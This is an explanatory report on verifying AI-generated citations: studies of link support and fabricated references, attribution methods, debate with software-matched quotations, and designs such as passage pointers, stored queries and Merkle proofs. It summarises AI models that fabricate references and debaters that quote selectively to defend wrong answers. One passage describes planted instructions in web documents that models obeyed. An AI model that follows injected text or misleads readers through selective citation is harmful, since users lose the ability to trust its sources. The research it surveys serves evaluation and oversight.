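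It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The original starting date was August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reported in July that an amendment postponing the duties for high-risk systems had just taken effect. The new date for credit scoring is December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a rejected customer could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems makes no sense until the rules that define them apply. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

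The table compares what each remedy lets the affected person verify.

| Remedy | Input data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a Cybercheck report | Sees some identifiers, but not their origin | No | No |
| Cybercheck's source code | No | Yes | No, without the missing data |
| GDPR explanation | Sees which of her data the company used | In outline | Partly, if she learns what would have changed it |
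| Secret material before a court or authority | Only what it lets her see | Only what it lets her see | Only if someone runs the assessment again |
| US credit-file rule | Yes, and can dispute errors | Sees the main factors | Can correct the file and reapply |
| Article 86 | May see the main elements of the decision | Learns the AI system's role | No |

None of these remedies would help the tenant check whether her claim against the landlord will fail, because the assistant gave her advice and nobody made a decision about her. But if she lives in the United States and the next landlord rejects her because of a tenant-screening report, he would have to name the company that supplied it. She could then see her file and dispute any unpaid bill listed there that isn't hers.

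## Research reports whose links do not support the text

Several AI companies offer research tools that search the web, sometimes more than a hundred times, and write a long report with dozens of links. Readers can open most of the linked pages, but checking forty of them at three minutes each would take two hours, and people seldom open even one. In one 2026 test of such reports, nearly every link from the leading models worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the text only 39% to 77% of the time. Even when a page supports a sentence, the model may have written the sentence from memory and added the link afterwards.

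### Three tests for each link

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC had 14 language models search the web and write reports on questions that need several sources. They then used software to pair each sentence with its links. The software follows fixed formatting rules and uses no AI, so the same report always produces the same pairs. It also pairs a link at the end of a passage with any earlier sentences in that passage that have no link.

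Each pair then goes through three tests. The first checks whether the link works. A missing page, a timeout, a paywall or a block on automated visitors counts as a failure. In the second, a language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and checks whether it covers the same topic as the sentence. In the third, the fact check, a language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the matter uncertain.

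Suppose a report claims that a city's tenants won 62% of deposit disputes last year and links to the city's housing page. If the page explains how to file a dispute but gives no figures, the link passes the first two tests but fails the third.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Relevant page | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
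| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
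| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored well below their predecessors on the fact check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table may not describe their current products.

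The samples may also be smaller than they seem. Onweller and colleagues mention 130 questions, but the percentages in the second column are all multiples of one thirtieth, and several of them are impossible with 130 questions. If each model answered 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores are based on five reports.

### Why a working link says little

GPT-5.4 had only one failed link in 2,159 evaluations, while 19.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's links failed. But fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations passed the fact check, so a reader can't tell from one of its working links whether the page supports the sentence.

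The next table shows how much a reader would learn from the first two tests, assuming that a citation that fails either one also fails the fact check.

| Model | Support among all citations | Among working links | Among relevant pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 42% | 57% |

For the two stronger models, finding a relevant page hardly changes the odds of passing the fact check. This is probably because a search engine already returns real pages on the right topic, so a model that copies addresses from the results will pass the tests for whether a page exists and is relevant. The fact check depends on what the model then writes about the page.

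A reader with little time can still learn something by opening a few links at random. If five out of five support the text, the report is probably better than GPT-5.4's average, because at that model's support rate of 48%, this would happen only about 2% of the time. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate, it would happen 27% of the time. But a random sample can easily miss the sentence on which a decision depends, so that sentence is worth checking separately.

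### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, since a model reading more pages has more chances to mix them up. The pairing rule could also explain the drop. If longer searches lead to longer passages with one link at the end, the software will pair that link with more sentences, including some that the model may have based on other pages.

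A report with a lower share of supported sentences may still contain more of them, since a report based on two searches may make only a handful of claims. The results do not include the number of citations at each depth. A reader who wants a broad survey might accept a lower rate, but a long list of links is not a sign that the text is more reliable.

### Judging the judge

The fact check could also be too strict. If the judge was given only part of each page, as in the relevance test, it would have marked facts further down as missing. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report how often its judgments matched those of human reviewers.

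*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, an alternative to paying doctors to check every answer, which would be slow and expensive. The system generates medical questions, collects answers with sources from language models, and uses another language model to check whether the sources support the answers' statements. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of these judgments.

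An error rate of 12% matters more for good systems than for mediocre ones. Suppose a judge is wrong about 12% of supported sentences and 12% of unsupported ones. If 47% of a model's sentences are supported, the judge will pass 48%, because its mistakes nearly cancel out. If 85% are supported, it will pass only 77%. This judge would leave GPT-5.4's score about right but make Claude Opus 4.5 look worse than it is. The gap between working links and supported text would remain large for both.

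*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, summarises SourceCheckup's result as showing that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that search for documents. Full support is a demanding standard. If an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is about 35%. But one unsupported statement about a dose can matter more to a patient than nine correct statements about symptoms.

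*When fluency outpaces provenance* also distinguishes whether a source supports the text from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A page on adult doses may fully support a sentence about a drug and still be the wrong page for a parent with a sick child. An automated comparison of the sentence with the page would not detect this, because the mismatch is between the page and the reader.

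### References that nobody can confirm or rule out

Scientific references without links are harder to classify. In Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, the researchers had four models without web search write short academic paragraphs with references on 144 questions. The models were Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open ones. Zhao and colleagues looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly catalogues and scored the best match for each:

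s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here, t is how similar the titles are, a is how much the authors overlap, y is whether the years agree, and v is how similar the journal or conference names are, each scored from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more means the reference exists. A score below 0.60, or no match at all, means it is fabricated. Anything in between is "unresolved".

Suppose a model gives the correct title, year and journal of a real paper but gets all the authors wrong. The reference scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. If the model instead invents a paper whose title is 70% similar to a real one, with half of that paper's authors and the same year and journal, the reference scores 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.72. Both references are unresolved, even though only the first paper exists.

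Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real. They could not determine whether the other 15 were real. The sample is small, but it suggests that an unresolved reference from a model without search is much more likely to be fabricated than real.

The models tested were more likely to invent references when asked for recent papers. When Zhao and colleagues asked for papers from recent years only, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all the references still had a year in the requested range, but the models often failed to name real papers. *GhostCite* found a similar pattern in its test of 13 models, where the share of invalid references rose from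 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025.

The meaning of a failed search also depends on who wrote the reference. *GhostCite* describes a program that searches for each title and flags it if no result is at least 90% similar. The researchers checked 400 flagged references from language models by hand, and 392 (98%) were invalid. They also ran the program on 2.2 million references in papers that eight leading computer science conferences published from 2020 to 2025. It flagged 2,530, which 16 people spent about a month checking. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. More than half of the 2,530 were real papers that the program had missed, and the rest were websites and other non-academic sources. Invented references are rare in published papers, so most failed searches there have other causes.

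Some cases remained uncertain even after that month. One 2024 security paper cited a study of hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a computer chip) that several other papers also cite. Nobody could find the study, and its volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records. The researchers suspect that such references may point to internal or restricted papers, but they still count them as "ghost citations". This may overstate how many are invented, but someone without access cannot tell a restricted paper from an invented one.

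A reference that appears in many papers can still be wrong. Sixteen papers cited a real study called AugMix with the same wrong title, apparently because the citation button on a conference website supplied it. Chatbots are also unreliable at checking references. When the researchers gave the 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

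### Links added to an answer from memory

A page can support an answer without having influenced it, but a citation is faithful only if the page did both. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of their earlier study, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues propose two tests of faithfulness. The first changes the relevant facts in the cited document, after which the model should change its answer or base it on something else. The second adds an irrelevant document, which the model should not start citing for the same statement. Wallat and colleagues ran only the second test, on Command R+, because the first would require a better understanding of how the model reaches its answers.

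The researchers used questions that people had typed into a search engine and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then pasted "Carl Weathers" into a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added that passage to the others and asked again. This time the model also cited the Nixon passage.

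The table includes only cases in which the model repeated its original statement, as it did about two thirds of the time.

| Where the researchers pasted the words | Cases | Model cited that passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

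The 12% is the clearest evidence that Command R+ sometimes cites a passage just because it contains the right words. The higher figures are harder to interpret because adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage already about *Rocky* may be enough for it to support the answer, and the model could then have used it. Wallat and colleagues recognise this possibility. The test also does not show where the answer came from. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and could have taken the name from either passage before adding a useless third citation.

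### Removing passages to see what changes

A more direct way to find out what a model used is to take passages away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by measuring how likely the model is to produce the same answer without them. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove random sets of passages and record the probability of the original answer each time.
2. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which passages are present.
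3. Use each passage's weight in the formula as its score.

Suppose a research tool has retrieved three passages about a tenant's deposit. Passage A is a statute that gives landlords 30 days to return it, B is a blog post that mentions "about a month", and C is about repairs. The tool answers "30 days". There are only eight combinations of the three passages, so all of them can be tested. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is for a model that already knew the rule.

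| Passages present | Probability of "30 days" | Same, if the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95% |
| C | 20% | 95% |
| B | 33% | 95% |
| B and C | 33% | 95% |
| A | 80% | 95% |
| A and C | 80% | 95% |
| A and B | 89% | 95% |
| A, B and C | 89% | 95% |

ContextCite converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a probability cannot rise above 100% however many passages support the answer. In the middle column, 20% becomes −1.39, 33% becomes −0.69, 80% becomes 1.39 and 89% becomes 2.08. The following formula then fits all eight rows, with a, b and c equal to 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not:

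log-odds = −1.39 + 2.77a + 0.69b + 0c

The statute has by far the highest score, so a link to it would be faithful. The repairs passage had no effect. In the last column, every passage scores 0 because the model would have answered "30 days" anyway. A link to the statute would then support the answer but would not be faithful to how the model produced it.

Removing only one passage at a time is simpler but can mislead when sources repeat each other, as web pages often do. Suppose the probability is 5% without A and B, and 90% with either or both. Removing only A or only B leaves it at 90%, so both would score 0. If the test also includes cases where both are removed, the best-fitting formula gives each a weight of 2.57. The formula fits less well than in the first example because it cannot represent the fact that either passage alone is enough.

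Testing every combination of sentences quickly becomes impossible, because 98 sentences can be combined in more than 10²⁹ ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so they use a fitting method that pushes most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough. On question-answering and summarisation tasks with two small models, the method found influential sentences better than the alternatives they tried, such as removing one sentence at a time or looking for similar wording.

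A passage can score highly and still contradict the answer, as happens when a model misreads "30 business days" as "30 days". Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard the high score as an advantage, because it leads a checker to the source of the mistake. Ordinary citation methods look for a passage that agrees with the answer, so they may find nothing.

The method is of little use to someone who has only the finished report, because it requires the model, everything the model retrieved, and the probability of the original text each time part of the retrieved material is removed. It also takes a lot of computation, since each new example needs its own set of removals, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation, for example by running the removals on a smaller model, but the smaller model's scores match the original model's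 behaviour less closely. A company could run such tests on a sample of its own reports.

### Whether support is enough

Fok and Weld's view that verifiability matters more than faithfulness is strongest for a simple fact that the tenant can read in the statute herself, such as the 30-day rule. Human writers also often recall a fact and then look up a reference for it, and the search can show them that they remembered it wrong.

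A citation can faithfully show where a model got its answer and still be a bad one. If a model answers a legal question from an unreliable blog and links to that blog, the reader would be better off with a link to the statute, even if the model never used the statute.

On the other side, a system that writes first and then looks for agreement can find a page to support almost anything on the open web. In the tenant's illustrative table, the source supported 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, so finding support raised the chance that the answer was right from 80% to 96%. Suppose a search for agreement finds a supporting page for 60% of wrong answers. The figure becomes:

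(0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.72 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 86%

The same page is weaker evidence if the system searched only for pages that agreed with an answer it already had. A system that reads before answering can still choose a one-sided page, but contrary evidence could at least change its answer.

An unfaithful citation can also hide the real source of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested web-style documents that contained planted instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore everything else. When the model followed these instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. A model influenced this way could cite a respectable page that agrees with its answer, and a reader who checked only that page would not learn who had shaped the answer.

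Wallat and colleagues add that a guarantee that the model used the sources it cites would let people judge an answer by the credibility of those sources instead of trusting the model blindly. This would be most useful for the links a reader doesn't open, which in a long report are nearly all of them. But the guarantee would also have to cover whether the sources support the text, as the researchers' definition does, because a model can use an article from a respected journal and still misstate what it says.

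Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some evidence that knowing which passages a model used can help find its errors. They asked a model to judge its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of two test sets. It told right answers from wrong ones better when it saw only the passages that ContextCite ranked as most influential than when it saw all of them. However, the shorter text may simply have been easier to check. A comparison with equally short passages chosen for their similarity to the answer would show whether influence mattered.

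For a single factual sentence, a supporting link is enough if the reader opens the page and can understand it, which an exact quotation would make easier. Faithfulness matters more for a report's overall conclusion, which depends on how the system chose and weighed its sources. In a report on whether a tenant should sue, every sentence could have a supporting link while the recommendation came from the model's memory or from a page it never cited. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. If a tool then searched for a page to confirm the answer, it could label the link as found afterwards, so the tenant would know that the answer did not come from that page.

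## Designs that let a reader check a source

If a tool labels a link as found afterwards, readers have to trust the label. Four other designs give them something to test: a quotation that software has matched with the original text, a pointer to an exact passage, a stored database query that can be run again later, and a published code that exposes changes to secret data. Matched quotations have the best experimental support. In a 2024 study, people who could not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after reading a debate between two AI models, with genuine quotations from the story marked. None of the four designs shows that a source is true or that the AI used it to reach its answer.

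### Quotations matched by software

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put people in much the same position as the tenant. They had to choose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, had the full text of the story, and each argued for one of the answers in three rounds of up to 150 words.

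The models marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for the same words. It ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required an exact match. The transcript showed each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

In a second version, called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered questions. This is closer to the tenant's situation because a chatbot normally argues for one conclusion. The table shows how often people and language models chose the right answer.

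| What the judge had | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model's arguments, with checked quotations | 78% | 54% |
| Two models' arguments, with checked quotations | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | At least 89% (expected) | 92.5% |

The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 people, partly for the quality of their explanations, so the general public might do worse. The 78% and 88% come from the same 47 questions, but the 60% comes from a separate experiment with different questions, so the advantage of two models over one is better established than the 28-point advantage over no help.

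Quotations seem to have helped judges a good deal. When Khan and colleagues removed them, language models judged less accurately, because a model arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, the models judged more accurately than they did with the full debate. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people, but 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Language models sometimes believed quotations even when they were marked as unverified.

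### Genuine words, wrong conclusion

People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and found that in 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a model arguing for the wrong answer. The model had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out those that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether any existed.

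In a debate, an opponent with the same text has a reason to quote a passage the other side left out, but may fail to find it. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Some answers are also hard to prove with quotations because they depend on what a story implies.

With language models as judges, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive but fell as the single consultant became more persuasive. Matched quotations may therefore protect the tenant less as her assistant gets better at arguing, unless an opponent argues the other side.

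In a debate printed in Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, both sides find quotations to support their answers. They disagree about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. One model quotes a woman who looks forward to building a community and having many children, and the other quotes a grandfather who boasts of making a hundred million dollars. Both quotations can be accurate even though at least one of the conclusions is wrong.

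Legal texts are even easier to misuse in this way, because judges often repeat an argument before rejecting it. Suppose a judgment reads: "The tenant argues that a landlord who misses the deadline loses the whole deposit. We disagree." An assistant could quote "a landlord who misses the deadline loses the whole deposit", and the software would verify it. A program that ignores punctuation would also accept "No tenants may sue" as a match for "No, tenants may sue."

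The match also doesn't measure faithfulness. Khan and colleagues assigned each debater an answer before it searched the story for support, so even the quotations for the right answers were the kind of citation that Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful.

### Later debate experiments

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-text test with other models and two more sets of questions. Judges again did better with debate than when they answered without the text, but worse than when they could read it. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates about hidden stories, which raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Both studies used language models as judges, so they do not test whether the 88% result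 for people can be replicated.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and the debaters had no private text to quote. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer did not improve it. This supports the value of an opponent, but guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy.

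The difference between 57.6% and 88% is consistent with Khan and colleagues' warning that their result depends on verified evidence, without which the debater with the wrong answer could invent another story. But the difference does not measure how much matched quotations help, because the questions, models and judges were all different.

The company that runs the database could use a program to compare the quoted words with the judgment, without giving the tenant an account. She would then know whether the words in her assistant's answer came from the judgment. If a second assistant with access to the database argued that her claim would succeed, she might also see the sentence that follows those words in the judgment.

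### Pointers to a passage

A system can also prevent misquotation by copying the quotation from the document itself, so that the model never has to write it. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature that the company introduced in 2025 for developers who use its Claude models, works in three steps:

1. The developer supplies documents, and the software divides their text into sentences. The developer can also choose the divisions.
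2. The model writes its answer and marks claims with references to one or more of these passages.
3. The software turns each reference into a location and copies out the text it finds there.

In Anthropic's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers that the grass is green, the response includes the document's number, the character positions 0 to 20, and the first sentence. For a PDF, the response gives page numbers instead of character positions.

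In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic wrote that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A newer version omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism. The guarantee covers only the location of the cited text, so a citation can meet it without supporting the claim, as Command R+'s citation of the Nixon passage for the cast of *Rocky* would have.

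The developer decides which documents the model receives. If somebody uploads an invented judgment under the name of a real case, the software will produce valid pointers to it. The developer can also attach a description that the model reads but cannot cite. Anthropic's example of such a description is "This is a trustworthy document", and the feature does not check whether that is true.

Some claims may not get a citation. Anthropic tells developers who use the citation feature to extract data that they should check that each value has a citation, because the software does not guarantee one. The feature also cannot cite images in PDFs, or scanned documents that have no readable text. This could exclude a photograph of a damaged flat or an old judgment.

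It is less clear how well the pointers support the answers. Anthropic tested its own feature and reports that it missed fewer relevant passages and cited fewer irrelevant ones than prompting a model for citations did. An independent test by Onweller and colleagues included several Claude models, but it measured links in web reports, not pointers to passages that a developer had supplied.

Showing the source passage beside a claim mainly helps readers by letting them check it faster. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that her landlord must return the deposit within 30 days, and quotes the source next to the claim: "The landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days of receiving the tenant's new address in writing." She can see immediately that the answer left out a condition. If the assistant had only linked to a ninety-page document, she might never have found the condition.

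A reader sees the cited sentence only if the app displays it. The developer Simon Willison points out that Claude's citation feature returns pieces of text with citations attached, while his own program expects plain text. An app that kept only the text would discard the citations the reader needs to check the answer. Even if the app displays the cited sentence, the reader may miss an exception in the next one, so a link to the surrounding page is still useful.

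### Stored queries

A pointer is of little use when the answer draws on a database whose records change. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that landlords won three of four recent deposit appeals. A few months later, she gets access to the database and finds that it lists only two wins. She cannot tell whether the assistant misread the records or somebody has since corrected them.

Scientists have the same problem with measurements that other researchers later revise. In 2015, the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, published a solution in the Working Group on Data Citation's *Data Citation of Evolving Data*. The draft revision by Rauber and Parsons (2025), *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, keeps the same core method. The organisation that runs the database has to do four things:

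1. Keep old versions of each record, with the time of every change.
2. Store the query together with the time it ran.
3. Calculate a checksum, which is a short code that depends on the result.
4. Give the query a permanent identifier that leads to a page where users can run it again.

In this invented example, the assistant looked up four cases in a database on March 1. On June 10, the database added a new version of case C with the winner corrected and kept the old version.

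| Case | Winner | Visible from | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tenant | January 5 | |
| B | Landlord | January 5 | |
| C, original | Landlord | January 5 | June 10 |
| D | Landlord | January 5 | |
| C, corrected | Tenant | June 10 | |

For a simple checksum, count a tenant's win as 1 and a landlord's as 2, multiply each by the case's position in the list, and add the results:

March 1: (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 19

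After June 10: (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 16

If the tenant opens the identifier in July, the database runs the query on the data as it stood on March 1. It returns three wins for landlords and the same checksum, 19, so she knows she has the same result the assistant had. She can also run the query on the current data, which gives two wins and a checksum of 16. Because the result has changed, it gets a new identifier. She learns that the assistant reported the data correctly and that the figure is now out of date.

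The same rows in a different order can produce a different checksum, so Rauber and Parsons want databases to sort their results consistently. They also want queries to avoid calculations, such as averages, that might come out differently on another computer system. In the example, the query returns the four rows, and the assistant counts the wins afterwards.

They include similarity scores among the calculations to avoid, which is awkward for AI tools because retrieval usually depends on these scores. A later version of the search software might rank different documents first. A tool could avoid this problem by storing a list of the documents its search returned and treating a request for exactly those documents as the query.

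A stored query also provides some evidence about faithfulness. If the query's timestamp is earlier than the answer's, the system did not find the records by searching for support afterwards. The model could still have ignored the records and answered from memory. Detecting that would require something like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' removal tests.

Organisations sometimes have to delete data, for example because the law requires it. The query will then return something different, and a reader can tell from the checksum that the original result is gone but can't use it to recover the data. Rauber and Parsons say that the page the identifier leads to should remain available. That page can have access restrictions and doesn't have to show the query, so a permanent identifier for the Tenancy Appeals Database might still lead the tenant to a request for payment.

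Repeating a query also repeats any mistakes in the database. If a tenant actually won case C, the March result was wrong from the start, and the matching checksum would only confirm that the assistant had received the incorrect record. The company that keeps the records also keeps the checksum, so it could alter both. Publishing a more secure checksum where the company cannot change it would make this tampering detectable.

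### Commitments to closed data

Different results can easily give the same simple checksum. It would also be 16 if landlords had won cases A, B and C and a tenant had won D. Real systems use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

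A company can publish a hash of its whole database, for example in a newspaper or a public register. This commits the company to the contents without releasing them. If the company later changes a single letter, the hash of the altered database will not match the published one. But an auditor who wanted to check one record would need the whole database to calculate the hash.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. Let H be the hash function and A, B, C and D the four original records from March:

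h₁ = H(A), h₂ = H(B), h₃ = H(C), h₄ = H(D)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The company publishes only the root. To prove that record C was in the database, it gives the auditor C, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor then calculates:

1. h₃ from record C
2. h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄
3. the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄

If the result equals the published root, record C was in the set and has not changed since. If the company had replaced the landlord's win with a tenant's, h₃ would be different, and so would h₃₄ and the root. The auditor has seen one record and two hashes, but not A, B or D. Each additional hash doubles the number of records the proof can cover, so a proof for about a million records needs only 20 hashes.

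Someone can guess a short, predictable record from its hash. For example, an auditor who has h₄ and knows everything about case D except the winner could hash both possible versions and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it releases the record.

The company must also publish the root before anyone disputes the answer. Otherwise, it could alter the record and then calculate a matching root. Everyone must see the same root, or the company could show different people different versions of the database. To make a legitimate correction, the company can publish a new root with a new date and keep the old version, as in the stored-query method.

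None of this shows that a record is true. If a credit agency has the wrong address for a customer, it can commit to that address and the proof will still work. EU law allows a court to inspect a company's secret data in credit disputes, but the court could use such a proof only to confirm that it is seeing the data the company held at the time.

A company can also leave a record out before it publishes the root. In the tenant's dispute, the missing record could be a later decision that overruled C, the one her assistant cited. The proof that C is in the set would still be valid, although C is no longer good law. If the company deletes the data, as Cybercheck's maker did with most of its own, nobody can reconstruct it from the published hash.

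For court decisions, it would usually be simpler for publishers to let anyone look up a case number and see the names of the parties. Commitments are more useful when there is a good reason to keep data private, as with other people's credit histories.

### Paywalls and copyright

A checking tool cannot compare a claim with a text it has no permission to access. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) ran into this problem with *Ref Verifier*, a prototype for reviewers of scientific papers. The program looks up each reference, searches for a free copy of the full text, and has a language model find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. The reviewer can then click through to the highlighted passage. Checking a whole manuscript took a median of 11 minutes.

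Mocan and colleagues tested the search for full texts on 992 references from 23 papers.

| Field | References | Full text found |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 275 | 86% |
| Physics | 119 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 140 | 52% |
| Biomedicine | 458 | 35% |
| All | 992 | 57.6% |

Of the 421 missing texts, 113 were available free, but the program failed to find them. Another 77 had no identifier. The remaining 231 had no free copy, so even a perfect search would have missed 23% of all references. The program found only 35% of texts in biomedicine, where a false claim about a treatment could do serious harm.

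A paywall can also lead to a wrong verdict. In some cases, the program retrieved only the free first pages of an article and reported "Not Supported" instead of warning that it could not read the rest. The automatic checkers for case law make a similar mistake when they treat a case missing from a free database as invented.

Access alone would not make the verdicts reliable. On eight manuscripts, the program's verdicts matched one human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the program gave the more cautious verdict, "Partially Supported", where the annotator chose "Supported". A reviewer can easily correct such a verdict with the passage on screen, but has nothing else to go on if they cannot open the article.

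Mocan and colleagues consider the obstacles to wider use mostly social and economic. Authors often post free early versions of their papers, but these may differ from the final text, and copyright agreements often restrict their use. Separate agreements with each publisher would be legally safest, but there are too many publishers for a small research team to negotiate with. Publishers or groups of institutions would be better able to arrange the rights.

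A publisher could also offer a free page where anyone could paste a quotation and see whether it appears in the publisher's copy of a judgment. The tenant could then detect an invented quotation without a subscription. She would still need the surrounding text to detect a misleading one, but for a single case that might be only a page or two.

The table compares what the four designs can show, assuming that the reader trusts whoever runs the software and that the company published its hash before giving the answer.

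| Design | Existence | Support | Faithfulness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched quotation | The words are in the text | Partly, because the context may change their meaning | Not shown | The reader sees only the quoted words |
| Passage pointer | The passage is in the supplied document, which may itself be fake | The reader can compare the passage with the claim | Not shown | The reader sees the passage if the app displays it |
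| Stored query | The database returned these records on that date | The reader can compare the records with the claim | Can show that the search came before the answer, but not that the model used the records | The reader needs permission to run the query |
| Hash with Merkle proof | The record was in the database and has not changed | Only someone who sees the record can judge | Not shown | An auditor sees one record, and the rest stay closed |
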